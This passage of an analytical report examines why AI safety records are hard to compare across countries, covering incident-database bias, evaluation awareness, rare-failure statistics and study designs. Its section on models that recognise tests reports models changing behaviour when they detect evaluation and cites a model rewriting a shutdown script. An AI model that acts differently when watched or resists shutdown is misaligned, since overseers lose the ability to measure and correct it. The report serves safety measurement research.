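Counting real failures would avoid some of the problems with laboratory tests. Several databases try to do this, but not every failure reaches them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages before a failure is recorded: someone detects the harm, someone recognises AI as the cause, the information reaches a person who reports it, and the database picks up the report. Failures drop out at every stage, and the losses compound.

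In this invented example, country B has twice as many harmful failures as country A, but people in country B are less likely to notice and report them.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures | 100 | 200 |
| Someone notices the harm | 80 | 120 |
| Someone recognises AI as the cause | 60 | 60 |
| Someone reports it publicly | 45 | 15 |
| The database records it | 27 | 3 |

Judged by database entries, country A would look nine times as dangerous as country B. If B then passed a law that tripled the share of failures people report, its entries would rise from 3 to 9, and the law would seem to have made AI less safe.

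*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts 424 incidents for the United States, 59 for the United Kingdom and 53 for China in the AIAAIC database. China has about twenty times as many people as the United Kingdom and a large AI industry, so the figures probably reflect who reports AI failures more than where they occur. Journalists in China work under censorship, and officials may prefer to deal with a failure quietly.

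Language adds to the imbalance. The AI Incident Database takes its reports almost exclusively from English-language media, and a single contributor often supplies many of the articles about an incident, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). One contributor described searching for articles until time ran out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an automated monitor that finds incidents in "reputable international news outlets", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. But the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the underlying news feed as processing over 150,000 English articles a day. Both databases may therefore miss a harmful chatbot in Chengdu or Kraków.

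Studies of news coverage have the same limit. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover AI risks, but it uses only English articles, and the six countries include neither China nor any member of the European Union.

Popular products also attract more reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 incidents and links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products and journalists watch the company closely, so the high count may not mean that its products are unusually dangerous.

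One remedy is to divide incident counts by a measure of the attention AI receives. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the OECD's monitor, does this and finds that reported incidents are increasing but remain a stable share of all AI-related events the monitor detects. This corrects for growing news coverage but not for growing use. If people use AI much more often than before, the share could stay stable while the risk per use falls.

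Company figures don't solve the problem of comparing national safety records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of accounts a company bans partly depends on how much it spends on detecting abuse.

### Products that cross borders

A single failure can also involve several countries. If Airbnb's AI customer service agent gave a guest dangerous advice, the failure would involve a Chinese model, an American company that had customised it, and perhaps a customer in France. Researchers could count the failure against China, where the model was developed, or France, where the harm occurred. The two methods answer different questions, so researchers have to choose one before they collect the data.

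AI companies are often subject to the laws of countries other than their own. Anthropic and Mistral both signed the European Union's AI code, but the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic C+ and Mistral F, so something other than the code must explain the gap. If Anthropic makes a model safer to comply with a European rule and sells the same version everywhere, comparing American with European users would make the rule look useless, because both groups would have the safer model.

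One model's safeguards can also limit what another model learns. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the Chinese company Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Claude. Since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, few examples of such work would have reached Kimi K3, which could explain its weak hacking scores. If so, an American company's precautions made a Chinese product less dangerous. Even the possibility makes it hard to credit either country's rules for the result.

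Companies also choose where to launch, as manufacturers did in the comparison of medical devices. A strict regulator might discourage a company from releasing a risky product, which would improve the country's record even if no product became safer. But if official approval helps sales, it can attract risky products and worsen the record, because companies with doubtful products have the most to gain from approval. A country may also adopt strict rules because it has had a lot of failures, so its record could look bad even if the rules work.

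Most of the rules are also too new to have much of a record. SB 53, China's current testing standard and the European Commission's enforcement powers all took effect between November 2025 and August 2026. A year without a catastrophe under one of these rules is weak evidence that the rule works, because most earlier years had none either.

### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves during a test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness makes that assumption doubtful.

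Neo Research measured how often models recognised a test and changed their behaviour when placed in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent, Kimi K2.6 scored 60, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty.

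Large differences in how often models recognise tests could reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A misbehaves in 20 percent of real situations and model B in 10 percent. A recognises 80 percent of tests and B recognises 20 percent, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise one. In testing, A will misbehave 4 percent of the time and B 8 percent, so A will look safer even though it misbehaves twice as often as B in real situations.

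Concordia AI also observed frequent evaluation awareness in some of its tests, including one of resistance to being shut down, and advised readers to interpret those results cautiously. The 40 percent rate at which DeepSeek's model rewrote a shutdown script may therefore be too low an estimate for real use, or too high if the model treated the situation as fiction with nothing at stake.

A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test. This affects government, company and independent testers, but not equally. Testers who can read a model's written reasoning sometimes find a remark that the situation looks artificial, so they have a better chance of noticing the problem than testers who see only the answers. An official whose questions all follow a familiar pattern may get better results than one who imitates real users, and would have no reason to suspect that the tests were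 at fault.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The most serious failures should be rare, which makes them difficult to measure even if the model behaves naturally. If a tester runs 2,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that none happened to occur in those trials.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that such a result does not rule out at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For a large number of trials, this is about 3 divided by *n*, or 0.15 percent for 2,000 trials. At that rate, a million uses of the model under similar conditions would produce about 1,500 failures.

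| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 41 | 7% | 70,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same calculation applies when testers look for a dangerous success. In 41 attempts at developing an attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best American models averaged 20 successes in 41 attempts. That is strong evidence of a gap in ability, but Kimi K3 could still succeed on as many as 7 percent of similar tasks. It also completed the simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

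Comparing two countries takes far more trials than testing one model. A researcher would need about 235,000 trials of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, a difference between one that fails once in 10,000 uses and one that fails twice. Software can run that many simple questions, but experts can't judge that many answers about biology by hand.

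Attackers also do not behave like a random sample of users. If a jailbreak works 0.15 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 500 times has a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For weapons and cyberattacks, searching for the worst case usually reveals more than adding thousands of ordinary questions to a test.

### A fairer study

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) uses the usual method to compare AI regulation in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It draws on laws, earlier research and case studies to judge each regulatory system by criteria such as how well it reduces risks and adapts to change. This helps explain the rules, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail under them. Al-Maamari also accepts that political, cultural and economic differences limit direct comparison.

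To measure a rule's effect on safety, researchers could save versions of a product from before and after the rule and give both the same tests. They would also need to test a product that the rule didn't cover, because models can improve for other reasons. For example, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro became substantially safer between its April and August versions. China's rules on companion chatbots took effect in July, but researchers shouldn't credit them with the whole improvement, because most of Concordia AI's tests had nothing to do with companionship.

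Suppose a new law applies to one chatbot but not to a similar one. The regulated chatbot's failure rate falls from 10 to 6 percent, and the other's falls from 10 to 7 percent. If the two would otherwise have improved at the same pace, only about 1 percentage point of the 4-point improvement can be attributed to the law. That estimate would be too low if the developer of the unregulated chatbot had copied its competitor's precautions.

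Researchers should also compare weights with weights and services with services. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| | Weights alone | With the developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 60% | 30% |
| American model | 50% | 10% |

A tester who compared the Chinese weights with the protected American service would find a gap of 50 points. The gap would be 10 points between the two countries' weights and 20 between their services. Anyone can fill in the first column for open models, and CAISI's 2025 tests included OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. For closed models, the developer would have to provide a version without its outer safeguards, as American companies have already done for CAISI. Testers would also need access to the Chinese services to complete the table.

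Comparing incident counts between countries requires a common definition and a measure of use. In the earlier hospital example, the same theft of records counted as an incident in Europe but probably not in California. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording every incident the same way, including its severity and cause, and applying each country's legal definition afterwards. They would then divide the totals by the number of uses, which usually only the companies know. Agreeing on categories may take some work. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 40 percent did not fall clearly inside or outside the European Union's high-risk category.

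NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift. If testers elsewhere adopted similar practices, their results would be easier to combine.

### Data that researchers already have

Open-weight models are best suited to repeating earlier tests. A researcher in any country can download a Chinese model that CAISI evaluated, run it with and without guardrails, and see how much of the reported gap remains. But CAISI keeps some of its test questions private, so others can't repeat those tests exactly.

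Companies' own results are much scarcer, at least in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results it could match to a particular model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available by their launch date. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, and they had to assess any public chatbot they filed. Chinese officials could therefore contribute a great deal by publishing anonymised results from the filing process, including how many chatbots needed changes before they passed.

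The incident reports that California and the European Union now collect should be more complete than news databases for the kinds of incident they cover. But researchers will only be able to compare total incidents, not risks, unless the authorities also publish how many people use the systems.

### Japan and South Korea

Comparing two similar countries would avoid some of the confounding that arises in comparing China with the United States. Japan and South Korea are both wealthy democracies with strong electronics industries, and people in both countries use many of the same American chatbots. But Japan's AI law has no penalties so far, whereas South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines for breaking certain duties. South Korea announced a grace period of at least a year, so any effect of the fines may not appear until 2027.

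Researchers could examine how banks, shops and public offices in each country use the same foreign model. For instance, they might test whether an attacker can hijack a customer service agent and how quickly the company fixes the fault after a warning. Since the model would be the same, any difference in results would come mostly from the local companies and the rules they follow. Language could still matter, as it did for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the testers should first test the unmodified model in Japanese and Korean and account for any difference.

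Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, already has some of the necessary skills. On 30 October it published test results showing that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The test measured a Chinese model's capabilities, so it doesn't show how safely Japanese companies use AI. But if the institute and its South Korean counterpart gave the same tests to products in both countries, they could produce the kind of data needed to compare them.

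The comparison between South Korea and Japan is imperfect because South Korean companies may have changed their products before the country's law took effect, and large companies in both countries also have to satisfy American and European customers. Japan's planned penalties would allow a second comparison, with South Korea as the reference. Researchers would have to test Japanese products before the revised law takes effect, because they couldn't measure the products' earlier behavior afterwards.
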